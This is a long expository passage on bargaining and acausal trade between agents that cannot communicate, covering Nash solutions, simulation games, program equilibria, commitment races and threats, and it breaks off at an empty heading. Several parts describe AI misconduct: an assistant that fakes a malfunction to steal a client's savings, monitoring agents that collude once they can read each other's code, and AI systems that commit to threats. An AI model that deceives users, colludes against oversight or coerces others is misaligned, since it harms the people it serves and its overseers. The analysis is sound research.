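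This result depends on Alice valuing each unit as much when she is rich as when she is poor. If her returns diminished in the same way as Bob's, a rich Alice could help him while losing almost nothing. With stocks of 10 and 5, the Nash solution would then give her a gain of 1.41 and him 1.70. Raising her stock to 1,000 would mostly benefit Bob, the poorer side, lifting his gain to 7.88 and hers only to 1.87.

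Bob's returns also have to diminish separately in each place. If they depended on the total spent on him across all places, a unit from Alice would be worth no more to him than one of his own. She could then gain only by getting back more than she gave, which would leave him worse off. Treutlein assumes additive separability, meaning that each agent's utility is the sum of separate contributions from each place. He concedes that this assumption rules out some value systems, such as caring about average happiness across the whole universe.

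The choice of rule also matters. In Treutlein's version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a party's ideal can be any feasible outcome, even one that ruins the other party, so Bob's ideal includes having all of Alice's wealth. Greater wealth therefore makes the deal worse for Alice. With stocks of 10 for her and 5 for Bob, she gains 0.96 and he gains 0.86, but if she has 1,000, her gain drops to 0.14 and his rises to 1.25. This doesn't happen if the ideals count only outcomes that leave both parties at least as well off as no deal. Alice then gains 1.30 and Bob 0.68 whether she has 10 or 1,000, almost the same as under Nash's rule.

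### A common weighted sum

Any point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. An agent can therefore find the weights for the Nash solution once and then maximise that sum in its own part of the universe, without considering the product of gains each time it acts. Alice and Bob reach the Nash solution if each maximises Alice's utility plus 1.92 times Bob's.

However, the agents have to use the same weights. Suppose Alice gives Bob's utility the same weight as her own, while Bob gives his 2.84 times the weight of hers. She spends 0.5 units on his values and he spends 4.03. Bob still gets 3.84, but Alice gets 10.47 instead of 11.31. Both would gain if Alice did a little more for Bob and he did a little more for her, because at the margin, raising Bob's utility reduces Alice's by less when she does it than when he does. Treutlein proves for separable utilities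 that the outcome is Pareto optimal if all agents maximise the same positively weighted sum, and that it is not if any two use different weights and the frontiers are smooth. At a kink in a frontier, slightly different weights may do no harm.

Oesterheld had already argued against weights that favour one's own values. If each of two agents can either take x for itself or give the other slightly more than x, agents that use such weights will take x, although both would do better by giving. He was only moderately confident that such weights always waste some of the gains, and he had no formal proof. Treutlein's theorem provides a proof for cases that meet its assumptions.

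A weighted sum gives less guidance when utilities are linear, as they are for the cakes. Maximising the sum then usually gives all the cake of one flavour to whoever has the highest weighted value for it, and Oesterheld notes that no choice of weights reliably benefits all three players. Nash's rule picks a division in which they all gain. It gives player 2 one and two-thirds strawberry cakes and player 3 the remaining third. But that third could come from player 1's strawberry cake or from player 3's own, and if players 1 and 3 each leave it to the other, player 3 gets no strawberry cake. Treutlein expects such ambiguity to be rare, because it requires two frontiers to have straight stretches with exactly the same slope.

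Oesterheld rejects putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, such as one from 0 for an agent's worst outcome to 1 for its best, and adding them up. His reason is that a millionaire who had to give a beggar's wishes equal weight would spend half her money on them and get little back. Similarly, when Alice has 1,000 units, the sum on the 0-to-1 scale is highest if she spends about 220 of them on Bob and he spends nothing on her.

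Oesterheld's own criterion is that everyone should expect the same gain from the compromise, though he leaves open how to measure it. He considers scaling each utility function by its variance, a measure of how widely its values spread, promising because under certain assumptions this gives every agent equal voting power. Treutlein objects that it can still make someone worse off. In his example, two players have two options each, and both get 0 if they do what they prefer. The variance-normalised sum is highest if player 1 switches, but that leaves player 1 with −1 and player 2 with 3. Player 1 can never get more than 0, so the players have no bargain to make. Treutlein concludes that agents should choose the outcome first and derive the weights from it.

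### Slug versus galaxy

Armstrong's *Gains from trade* (2013) proposes a utility scale for very unequal parties. In its example, the New Republic owns a galaxy and a slug owns perhaps one leaf. If they added up their utilities on a scale that ignored power, much of the galaxy's production would go to the slug, and the Republic would refuse. Armstrong instead sets each party's utility at 0 if there is no deal and 1 if it controls both parties' decisions. The parties then maximise the sum. Controlling the slug would bring the Republic one leaf at most, so that leaf is worth a full unit to the Republic. Controlling the Republic would bring the slug a galaxy's worth of leaves, so one leaf is worth almost nothing to the slug. The Republic's preferences therefore dominate the sum.

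The scale has the same end points as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but adding the scores together doesn't guarantee that both sides gain. In Alice and Bob's case, adding them leaves Bob worse off than if he had never dealt with Alice. The table lists Alice's gain and then Bob's when Bob has 5 units.

| Rule | Alice has 10 | Alice has 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.31, 0.68 | 1.31, 0.68 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, using all feasible outcomes | 0.96, 0.86 | 0.14, 1.25 |
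| Sum of utilities scaled from worst to best | 1.14, 0.77 | −220, 20.99 |
| Armstrong's rule | 3.75, −0.93 | 4.99, −2.94 |

Armstrong accepts that a party will sometimes lose. He argues that agents who don't know whom they will meet should expect each situation about as often as its mirror image, so they do better on average with the rule that yields the highest total. In the discussion below his post, Wei Dai pointed out that agents often know more than that. If Alice and Carol both value resources linearly, maximising the sum gives everything to whichever of them owns slightly more. Another commenter added that Alice should therefore turn down a gift that benefits them both if it would make Carol the richer one. Armstrong replied that any rule that maximises a sum behaves this way on a straight frontier, and that one could restrict his rule to deals in which nobody loses.

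Treutlein rejects the proposal for ECL because agents who expect to lose won't take part. He also doesn't think maximising a sum counts in its favour, since every Pareto-optimal outcome maximises some weighted sum.

### Doubt about the partner

Alice and Bob each know that the other exists, but distant agents can only estimate how likely that is. Suppose two agents can help each other, and that an agent who gives x units of help loses x²/2, while the recipient gains x. If both certainly exist, each should give 1 unit, because the loss from giving any further help would exceed the gain from the extra help received in return. Each then loses ½ and receives 1, for a net gain of ½.

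Now suppose each thinks the other exists with probability q. Each should then give only q units, at a cost of q²/2. It receives q units with probability q, or q² on average, so its expected gain after the cost is q²/2. When q is one half, the gain is an eighth, compared with a half when q is 1. Armstrong called this the double decrease. The partner is less likely to exist, and if it does, it gives less because it has the same doubts.

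Armstrong's *Acausal trade* series shows that the double decrease depends on when the agents strike their bargain. If they could bargain before any of them existed, they would agree to help each other fully. Provided their values count whether or not they come to exist, each would then expect to gain q/2, which falls only in proportion to q. But an agent that already knows it exists gives up ½ for certain and receives q on average, so it loses from this agreement when q is below one half. If agents join only when they expect to gain, the double decrease gets worse, because they abandon some trades.

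Treutlein studies a similar uncertainty about what others value. In his model, many agents belong to two types, and each agent believes that any other agent has the other type's values with probability q and its own type's values otherwise. The lower q is, the less an agent can expect to gain from trade. The next table uses his formulas to show each type's gain under the Nash solution, as a percentage of what it would get without a deal. The logarithmic column assumes a billion units of resources.

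| Probability q | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 0.14% | 4.3% |

Halving a small q cuts the gain to about a quarter with square-root returns, but only to about half with logarithmic returns. This is because agents spend more on each other in the logarithmic case. When q is 10 per cent, they devote 10 per cent of their resources to the other type's values, compared with 1.2 per cent in the square-root case. Logarithmic returns start very high and fall quickly, so it is worth spending something even on an unlikely partner. This advantage depends on having a lot to spend. With 100 units instead of a billion, the gain is only 0.7 per cent when q is 5 per cent, and no trade takes place when q is below 1 per cent.

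Treutlein takes the logarithmic case from *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler 2018), a talk about what would happen if AI multiplied humanity's resources a thousandfold. Suppose two parties each own half of all resources, and utility is the base-10 logarithm of resources. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one party takes 90 per cent of it, that party gains 0.43 in utility and the other loses 0.52, whereas an equal split would give each a gain of 0.18. If the total grows a thousandfold, the 90/10 split gives gains of 3.26 and 2.30, and an equal split gives each 3.00. Both parties are then far better off under either split, and Drexler argues that the small extra gain from taking the larger share is not worth the risk of a conflict.

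In both scenarios, the grab adds about 0.26 for the party that makes it, so it looks small only compared with the total gain. A later essay, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), acknowledges this and notes that most people would be much keener to double an income of $100,000 than to double a windfall of $100 million, although these are equal improvements on a logarithmic scale. If Drexler is right about how people see such gains, silent bargainers with a great deal to win should care more about using the same rule than about which rule it is.

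### Leaving someone out

With three or more parties, some of them may do better by making a smaller deal among themselves. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players can each produce 3 units for themselves. Players 1 and 2 can each instead produce 2.5 units for each of the two of them, or 2 for each of the three players. Player 3's only alternative is to produce 0.5 for each of the others and nothing for itself. The Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67, so player 3 gains the most even though it still produces only for itself. Without player 3, players 1 and 2 could get 5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also gives them less than that, with 4.5 each for players 1 and 2 and 5 for player 3.

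Both rules depend only on which combinations of payoffs are possible, not on who would produce them. Armstrong complained that Nash's solution would be the same even if one party had no decisions to make. Treutlein makes the related point that the anonymity axiom can require equal treatment for players who contribute very different amounts.

An outcome is coalitionally stable if no group could make all its members better off by breaking away. In the example, the outcome where players 1 and 2 get 5 each and player 3 gets 3 is stable. Treutlein proves that a stable outcome always exists when utilities are separable, even if outsiders respond with whichever efficient compromise is worst for the group that leaves. But a stable outcome can leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In another of his examples, players 1 and 2 pursue their own goals, and each produces 5 for itself and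 also 5 for player 3. Player 3 produces another 5 for itself, for a total of 15. If players 1 and 2 switch to a goal they share, they get 8 each and player 3 is left with 5. No feasible outcome gives the pair 8 each and player 3 its original 15, so any deal that protects player 3 gives the other two a reason to leave.

Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against using "everyone pursues their own values" as the disagreement point. He suggests using what each player could secure alone if the others chose the efficient compromise that was worst for that player, and says this would guarantee stability. It does not in his first example, because the new disagreement point is again 3 for each player, so the Nash solution is the same unstable split. The solution would be stable if the disagreement point were a stable outcome, but the agents would then have to settle on that outcome without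 contact.

How strictly an agent insists on fairness also affects which deals it can join. In another part of his *Acausal trade* series, Armstrong suggests that agents with the broadest ideas of what is fair will probably belong to the largest trading networks but profit less from each partner.

Oesterheld further argues that superrational agents should help similar reasoners who can't repay them. In a large universe, an agent may depend on others it can't help. Leaving out those who have nothing to offer is evidence that agents who reason like it will leave it out for the same reason. Players 1 and 2 would each give up two-thirds of a unit by keeping player 3 in the deal. On Oesterheld's argument, this could be worth it, but only if their choice is good enough evidence of how stronger agents elsewhere will treat them.

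## When one side predicts better than the other

Agents can be unequal in foresight as well as in wealth. One may be able to work out exactly what the other will do, while the other has only a general idea of how its partner thinks. Being able to predict can leave the predictor worse off, even though it can always ignore what it learns, because its partner may know about the prediction and choose differently in response.

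### Paying to learn the other's move

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies the case where only one side can predict. It takes an ordinary two-player game and gives one player, the simulator, an extra action. The simulator can give up an amount c of its payoff to run a copy of the other player, learn the exact move that player will make, and choose the best reply. The other player knows that this may happen but can't tell whether it has.

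In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could hire an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage them. If the assistant cooperates, it earns $50,000, which she and Bobble split. But Bobble could instead tell it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice expects this, so she doesn't hire it, and neither side gains. Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code, which lets Alice pay a programmer $7,000 to test it in a sandbox. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

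| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would be wasting her $7,000. If she always trusted blindly, Bobble would defect. In the equilibrium where they do business, both therefore randomise, and each does so at the rate that leaves the other indifferent:

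1. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating. By defecting, it gets 150 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. The two options are equally good when Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly otherwise.
2. Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. Blind trust earns Alice 25 − 125d on average, and simulating earns her 18 − 25d. These are equal when d is 0.07, so Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time.
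3. Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

Although only Alice can predict, Bobble gains more. Cheaper simulation would help only Alice. If simulation costs c thousand dollars, Bobble defects c per cent of the time and Alice gains 25 − 1.25c, so she gains as much as Bobble only when simulation is free. She simulates 5/6 of the time whatever the price, because that rate depends only on Bobble's incentive to defect. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation games generally work this way. Between a finite number of critical prices, an equilibrium can be followed in which the simulator's behaviour stays the same while the simulated player's changes in proportion to the price.

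The ability to simulate does not guarantee a deal. In another equilibrium, Bobble defects at least 72 per cent of the time and Alice walks out without paying for a test. Bobble earns nothing in that case, so it has good reason to make itself predictable. Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which both players would gain if the simulated player could openly commit to a move first. If simulation is cheap enough, these games have an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the game without simulation, provided that the simulator's choice among replies that are equally good for itself never matters to the other player.

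The prisoner's dilemma is not in this class. Defecting is the best reply to either move, so a simulator would defect whatever it learned, and the simulated player would have no reason to cooperate. Simulation worked for Alice and Bobble because only Bobble's honesty was in doubt.

### When simulation hurts the simulator

Kovařík and colleagues also describe the commitment game, in which the simulator would be better off without the ability to simulate. The simulator is the row player, and its payoffs are listed first.

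| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is better for the column player whatever the row player does, so the row player plays Down and the payoffs are (2, 1). If the row player can simulate the column player without giving up any payoff, it answers Left with Down and Right with Up. A column player who expects this can get 1 from Left or 2 from Right, so it plays Right. The payoffs become (1, 2), which leaves the row player worse off by 1 and the column player better off by 1.

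The original outcome is still possible when simulation is free, because the row player can play Down without simulating while the column player plays Left. But simulating does as well as Down against Left and better against Right. If there is any chance that the column player will choose Right by mistake, the row player should simulate, and then the column player should choose Right on purpose. If simulating itself added even a little to the row player's payoff, only (1, 2) would remain. If it instead subtracted a little, both outcomes would be possible. In the one that is worse for the row player, it simulates half the time and averages slightly less than 1.

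The simulator loses because its ability to predict lets the other side move first. Subsidised simulation turns any game into a Stackelberg game, in which one player (here the simulated one) commits to a move and the other responds. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, the simulated player would choose its favourite event and get 2, and the simulator would follow and get 1. The simulator might still gain from this, because if both players would otherwise have randomised, as they do in one of the game's equilibria, each would have averaged only two-thirds.

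These results assume that the simulator always makes the best reply to what it learns. An agent that could commit to punishing certain moves might do better, and Kovařík and colleagues accept that the assumption limits how widely their results apply.

Prediction reliably helps the predictor in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the two sides therefore have nothing to trade. Suppose a simulator and the player it can simulate each pick a whole number from 1 to 10. The simulator wins $1 from the other player if the numbers match and pays $1 if they don't. Without simulation, it loses 80 cents a round on average. With free simulation, it wins $1 every time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game the option to simulate never leaves the simulator worse off or the simulated player better off.

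Simulation can also destroy a deal that would have worked. In another example, one player proposes a joint business that would earn them 100 each. The partner would protect its share with a four-letter password. The proposer could raise its payoff to 200 by guessing the password and stealing the money, but it would not try, because there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means jail. If it could simulate the partner's choice of password for less than 100, it would steal the money. The partner foresees this and turns down the business, which leaves both worse off. The proposer might not have wanted the ability to steal, but it cannot make the partner forget that it has it.

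Kovařík and colleagues describe a game that is unfair to the simulator if it never simulates the other player, and unfair to the other player if it always does. Either player can opt out, so they can profit only when simulating reduces the simulator's payoff, but not by too much. In general, it is computationally intractable to work out whether adding simulation creates an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every existing one. But when the reduction is small and no two payoffs are the same, finding all the equilibria takes very little computation.

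### Agent simulates predictor

In these games, the simulator benefits or suffers because the other player responds to its ability. The same problem affects decision theories that were meant to handle prediction well, such as updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of functional decision theory. A UDT agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. In the version discussed here, the agent searches for proofs of what each policy would lead to and adopts the policy with the best provable result.

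*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a bargaining game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, between a human and a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each is paid that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human doesn't know how UDT works in detail but has heard that it predicts very well. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, so she writes 9. The agent does foresee it, finds that 1 is the most it can get, and writes 1. (Writing 10 would be riskier for her, since the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to give way.)

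The human gets nine times as much as the agent, although the agent knows everything about her and she knows only one general fact about it. That fact is enough because what she writes determines what the agent writes. If she were wrong about this and the agent wrote 5 regardless, both would get nothing.

The AI researcher Gary Drescher found a similar difficulty in Newcomb's problem. It became known as "agent simulates predictor" through Slepnev's 2011 forum post *Example decision theory problem*. The boxes are the same as before, with $1,000,000 or nothing in the closed one and $1,000 in the other, but this time the predictor has less computing power than the agent. It can't simulate the agent, but it knows that the agent follows UDT and is able to simulate it. The agent then talks itself out of the million:

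1. It simulates the predictor and learns what the forecast is.
2. Since it has calculated the forecast, it is certain of it, and it stays certain whichever action it considers taking.
3. With the contents of the closed box apparently settled, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both.
4. The predictor can work through steps 1 to 3 without doing the agent's calculation. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the closed one empty.

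The agent gets $1,000. A less powerful agent that couldn't work out the forecast would still see the forecast as depending on its own choice, so it would take one box and get $1,000,000. Oesterheld's player lost influence in the same way when the postal worker told it what the others would do, but here the agent works out the forecast itself.

Some readers objected that the problem contradicts itself, because the forecast depends on the agent's decision and yet the agent treats it as fixed. The forecast and the agent's simulation of it are both correct, but being able to calculate the forecast does not make it independent of the agent's choice. Two identical programs could each calculate the other's move, and their moves would still have to match.

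A reasoner can be stronger because it has more computing power or because it starts from stronger axioms. In formal versions of the problem, each side can have one of these advantages. When the agent can search through longer proofs and the predictor has stronger axioms, the agent takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty. When the agent has the stronger axioms and the predictor has the longer search, the agent can prove that anything the predictor proves is true. It therefore knows that the closed box will be full exactly if it takes only that box, and it gets the million. Being able to trust the predictor's reasoning helps the agent more than being able to repeat the calculation. One could still defend taking both boxes in the first case, since the agent can't prove from its own axioms that the predictor's are even consistent.

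### Choosing a policy before computing

The usual proposal is for the agent to choose a policy before it works out the forecast. In principle the agent loses nothing by doing this. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* points out that an agent that chooses policies can always choose to react to whatever it observes, while an agent that only reacts cannot imitate every policy. UDT already chooses its policy before observing anything, but it fails in Slepnev's game because it can calculate the human's 9 and does so before choosing.

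*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Abram Demski, 2017) extends the idea to facts of this kind. Its agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. Early on, the inductor has not yet computed the forecast, so the forecast still seems to depend on the agent's policy. The agent picks the policy that seems best at that stage and sticks to it. In Drescher's problem, that policy is to take one box, and a predictor that can follow this short reasoning fills the box. The agent may simulate the predictor afterwards, as long as the result doesn't change what it does.

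A powerful agent that decides quickly, with a small part of its resources, gives its partner a chance to understand it. A weak predictor can follow a decision that depends on a few general considerations, but not one that depends on an enormous simulation. This advantage doesn't depend on the powerful agent's own beliefs.

The hard part is knowing when to choose. Logical inductors come with almost no guarantees about how good their beliefs are after a short time, so an agent that chooses too early may adopt a terrible policy. If it waits too long, it will know the forecast and face the original problem again. Demski left open how to pick a time between the two in a principled way, and he called the method "just a dirty trick" that gives no insight into the problem.

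The method also helps less in a bargain than against a predictor that simply reports what it foresees. Suppose the agent in Slepnev's game decides, before simulating the human, to write 5 whatever she does. If she understands this, she also writes 5 and they split the money equally. But if she has already settled on 9 without considering that the agent might do this, it gets nothing, when it could have had $1. It gives up the benefit of knowing her choice by refusing to let that choice affect its policy. If she also commits in advance, neither can respond to the other's decision, which leads to the commitment races discussed in the next section. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, doubts that a fully satisfactory version of this approach exists, that superintelligent systems would adopt it automatically, or that it would greatly improve bargaining between several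 agents.

### What a weaker reasoner can verify

The human in Slepnev's game needed only one reliable fact about a much stronger agent, but other bargains require more. A program such as DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, must be able to check the opponent's reasons.

Some reasons are harder to check than others. Duclaux and colleagues show that proving a search has failed can take a longer proof than any the search covered. Suppose instead that whenever a program searches all proofs of up to k symbols and finds nothing, there is a proof of at most k symbols that it will take its default action. Now consider a program that searches for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So it defects by default. By our assumption,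 there is then a proof of at most k symbols that it defects. The search would have found that proof, so the assumption must be wrong.

This can matter even between equally capable programs. CupodTrollBot, another program in Duclaux and colleagues' collection, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. It always cooperates with DupocBot, because its search for that proof is bound to fail. To be sure of this, however, DupocBot has to prove within its own limit that the search fails, the same step that left PrudentBot's results open. If it can, both cooperate and get $3 each under Hofstadter's payoffs. If it can't, DupocBot defects and gets $5, while CupodTrollBot gets nothing even though it cooperated.

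The programs in these results all have the same limit, but the underlying mathematics is also relevant to programs with unequal limits. Proving that a search for a proof of up to n symbols found nothing also requires showing that no contradiction can be derived within that length, because a contradiction would prove anything. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that such proofs need at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above zero. The required proof therefore grows with the stronger agent's search and eventually exceeds any fixed limit on the weaker agent. Nobody knows how soon this happens, since ε may be small.

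A strong agent that wants a weak one to trust it should have reasons for cooperating that can be proved briefly. Cooperating with anyone who follows a certain simple rule may meet this standard, but cooperating unless an exhaustive search finds something better does not, even if the search would find nothing. The stronger side has less trouble checking the weaker one, because it can handle proofs longer than the weaker side's whole search.

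Simulation, like recursive joint simulation, works only if the simulated agent can't tell that it is in a simulation. Kovařík and colleagues note that this becomes harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable. A partner might also share false code, or change its code after sharing it, but these problems don't arise between agents without contact, since they share no code.

### Seeing only part of the other's program

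In practice, an agent may have only partial knowledge of another's program. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. Each player has a transparency map that determines which belief its program receives when it faces a given program. A map that always gives the right program a probability of 1 makes the opponent fully transparent, while a map that gives the same belief every time reveals nothing. The two players can have different maps, so one can see more than the other.

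A program that has only partial information about its opponent loses some of its protection against defectors. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector whose actual code it reads. With partial information, it can prove only what the likely opponents would do, and the real opponent may not be one of them.

The most important factor is whether a player can change its behaviour without the other side noticing. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, whatever its program and whatever it learns about its opponent, it could switch to a program that looks the same from outside and takes any action it likes. If both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomises, reading each other's programs adds no stable outcomes to those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is still mutual defection.

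To measure the effect of transparency, they returned to the eight programs from their earlier test and varied two quantities. Transparency, t, is the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes. Caution is the minimum probability a program must give to opponents it would cooperate with in order to cooperate. They based the information either on how similarly the programs behave or on how similar their code looks. At each setting, they worked out the equilibria and repeated their population simulations.

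Cooperation emerged suddenly as transparency (t) rose. With caution at 0.8 and information based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection when t was 0.47. When t reached 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The next table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was possible for three levels of caution, where this was reported.

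| Caution | Information from behaviour | Information from code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below these thresholds the populations ended in mutual defection, apart from a few narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling. The sharp threshold depends on the answer to the open question about proof length. If proofs of failed searches fit within the limit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but that cooperation no longer begins at a single point. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI agents that are supposed to check one another, so they regard this cooperation as collusion. For their purposes, the thresholds suggest limiting what such agents can learn about each other.

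They did not test unequal transparency. The model allows the players to have different maps, but both had the same one in every experiment. One of their proofs does, however, imply what happens in the most extreme case, where B can read A's program exactly and A learns nothing about B. B can then switch to any other program without A noticing, so in any equilibrium where neither randomises, B must be making its best reply to A's action. In the prisoner's dilemma, that reply is to defect. A would then get $0 by cooperating, and it can secure $1 by always defecting, so it defects too. Both end up with $1, and B gains nothing from being able to read A's program. If A could also read B's program, they could each get $3.

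## When one side can commit first or threaten

Suppose two agents, A and B, have to divide 100 units. Each names a demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Slepnev's contest between a human and a perfect predictor was a small version of this demand game. If A knows that B has committed to demanding 90, A's best option is to demand 10, so B gets 90. If both have committed to demanding 90, both get nothing.

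Committing can look attractive despite this risk. Suppose each agent decides whether to commit to 90 without knowing whether the other has. Two uncommitted agents split equally, and an uncommitted agent that faces a demand for 90 takes the remaining 10. If the other agent has committed with probability q, committing yields 90(1 − q) on average and staying flexible yields 10q + 50(1 − q). Committing is better whenever q is below 80 per cent. If commitment becomes more common until it no longer has an advantage, q reaches 80 per cent and each agent averages 18 units, compared with 50 if neither had committed.

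### Being first without a clock

Ordinarily, the first mover acts earlier and lets the other side find out. Agents without contact share no clock and cannot observe each other's actions, but B's commitment can still come first if A predicts it and takes it as given when choosing its own demand. B could even live a billion years after A, provided A predicts B's commitment before making its own. If neither takes the other's commitment into account, both have moved first and their demands may be incompatible.

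In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents that make choices while learning about each other on their own subjective timelines. He focuses on consequentialists in a narrow sense, who choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone created their present options by behaving badly. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if it expects resisting to be worse, and threatens others if it expects them to give in. Among these agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the rest do.

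Each agent wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to, because it will adapt to whatever it learns. They would all do better if everyone thought for longer before committing. Kokotajlo believes acausal bargaining increases the pressure to commit early, since many others may be working out an agent's thoughts and acting on what they find. The agent can't bluff, and the longer it thinks, the more likely it is to discover a commitment it will yield to.

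Greater capability can be a handicap here. Suppose a short program always demands 90, and a far more capable agent studies its likely partners before choosing. The capable agent predicts the program's demand, sees that nothing can change it, and asks for 10. Because it can predict the demand, it ends up responding to the program's move, as the simulator did in the commitment game. But the program wins only against agents that yield. It can't tell when it is facing another program like itself, and when two such programs meet, both get nothing.

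Early commitments can cause conflict even if both sides mean to be fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory for a little while and then bind themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they learn about each other, they end up in a war that neither can call off. The two standards can lead to very different deals. When Alice was far richer than Bob, for example, she did much better under Nash's rule and he did much better under Treutlein's version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, so no deal would satisfy both if each insisted on the rule they preferred.

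Kokotajlo argues that intelligence may not protect agents from this problem, because the incentive to commit early pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to foresee it and choose better commitments. He also responds to the objection that people rarely carry out threats that would also harm themselves, replying that an AI could bind itself just by altering its code and may have less reason than a person to worry about its reputation. He was not certain that the problem was big, but in 2020 he added a note calling it one of the most important things to think about.

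### Updateless choice

A capable agent may not have to yield. An updateless agent picks its policy before working out what others will do, so it can choose the response to a demand for 90 that would be best if its partners can predict it. Partners who expect it to accept 10 have reason to demand 90, while a partner that foresees a refusal gains nothing from that demand and has reason to ask for less. The agent therefore adopts a policy of refusing and keeps to it even after predicting a demand for 90. Yudkowsky argues on similar grounds that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an apparent commitment.

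Kokotajlo is less reassured, because becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. The agent still has to decide how long to think first, and it is still under pressure to commit early. Soto objects that an updateless agent follows whatever policy looks best from its initial beliefs. If it initially believes that nearly everyone yields, the best policy may be to demand 90 and never back down, and the agent will stick to this policy even when it meets someone equally stubborn.

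A policy of refusal also deters only those who have taken it into account. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate this difficulty with an example in which two people's AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. If the assistants choose different times, there is no meeting and both people get a payoff of 0.

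| Time agreed | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose two people want to meet but prefer different slots, and each submits a program that can read the other's code. Each thinks the other's program will probably yield to a program that unconditionally insists on its owner's favourite slot, but hold out against any other. Each therefore does best to submit a program that insists unconditionally. Both do so, and they never meet. The programs can read each other, but their owners had to choose them beforehand, based on beliefs that turned out to be wrong. Similarly, an agent may commit because it expects its opponent to yield, when that opponent never would have.

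### Nash's threat point

A large demand puts the deal at risk, and a threat adds harm that the agent will do if there is no deal. Nash extended his theory to threats in 1953. In Treutlein's account, each party chooses an action to carry out if they fail to agree, and the payoffs from these actions become the disagreement point for the Nash solution. At the threat point, neither party could get a better bargain by changing only its own action. One of Nash's axioms is that a party never gains by losing some of its options, but in a commitment race a party often gains this way, because a flexible agent yields to one that has ruled out backing down.

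Treutlein gives an example with these payoffs, where the row player's come first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Bottom | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without a bargain, the players choose Bottom and Centre and get 3 each. If this is the disagreement point, the Nash solution is Top and Left, which gives each of them 4. But the column player can threaten to play Right, which would lower its own payoff by 1 and the row player's by 6. Bottom is still the row player's best reply, so the threat point is (−3, 2). In the new Nash solution, the row player chooses Top, while the column player chooses Centre three-quarters of the time and Left otherwise. The column player gets 4.75 and the row player 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get with no threat and no bargain.

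If the parties can shift payoffs between them one for one, a threat that would reduce the victim's payoff by h and the threatener's by c increases the threatener's share by (h − c)/2. An agent that can do great harm at little loss to itself therefore gets a much better deal, without having to carry out the threat.

Treutlein also proves that the bargain reached from a threat point is a dependency equilibrium. The row player will settle for 2.5 if it believes that refusing would be evidence that the column player chooses Right. If it believed that refusing was evidence of Centre instead, it would refuse and get 3.

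It is doubtful whether any of this applies to ECL, where agents cannot send each other threats. Treutlein thinks coercion should therefore be irrelevant. But he models ECL as bargaining even though nobody makes offers either, and if imagined offers matter, imagined threats might too. Against this, he notes that a threat requires committing to act against one's own interests, which people often cannot do credibly, and that rational agents should arguably refuse to be coerced. He expects threats to matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, but leaves the question open. Distinguishing extortion from a fair trade also requires a default outcome for comparison, and the right default for ECL is disputed.

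Threats would make no difference in the example of Alice and Bob. The worst either can do to the other is give no help, which is also what happens without a deal, so the threat point is the same as the ordinary disagreement point. Threats become possible when an agent can produce things that another considers bad, and a richer agent could then produce more of those things.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

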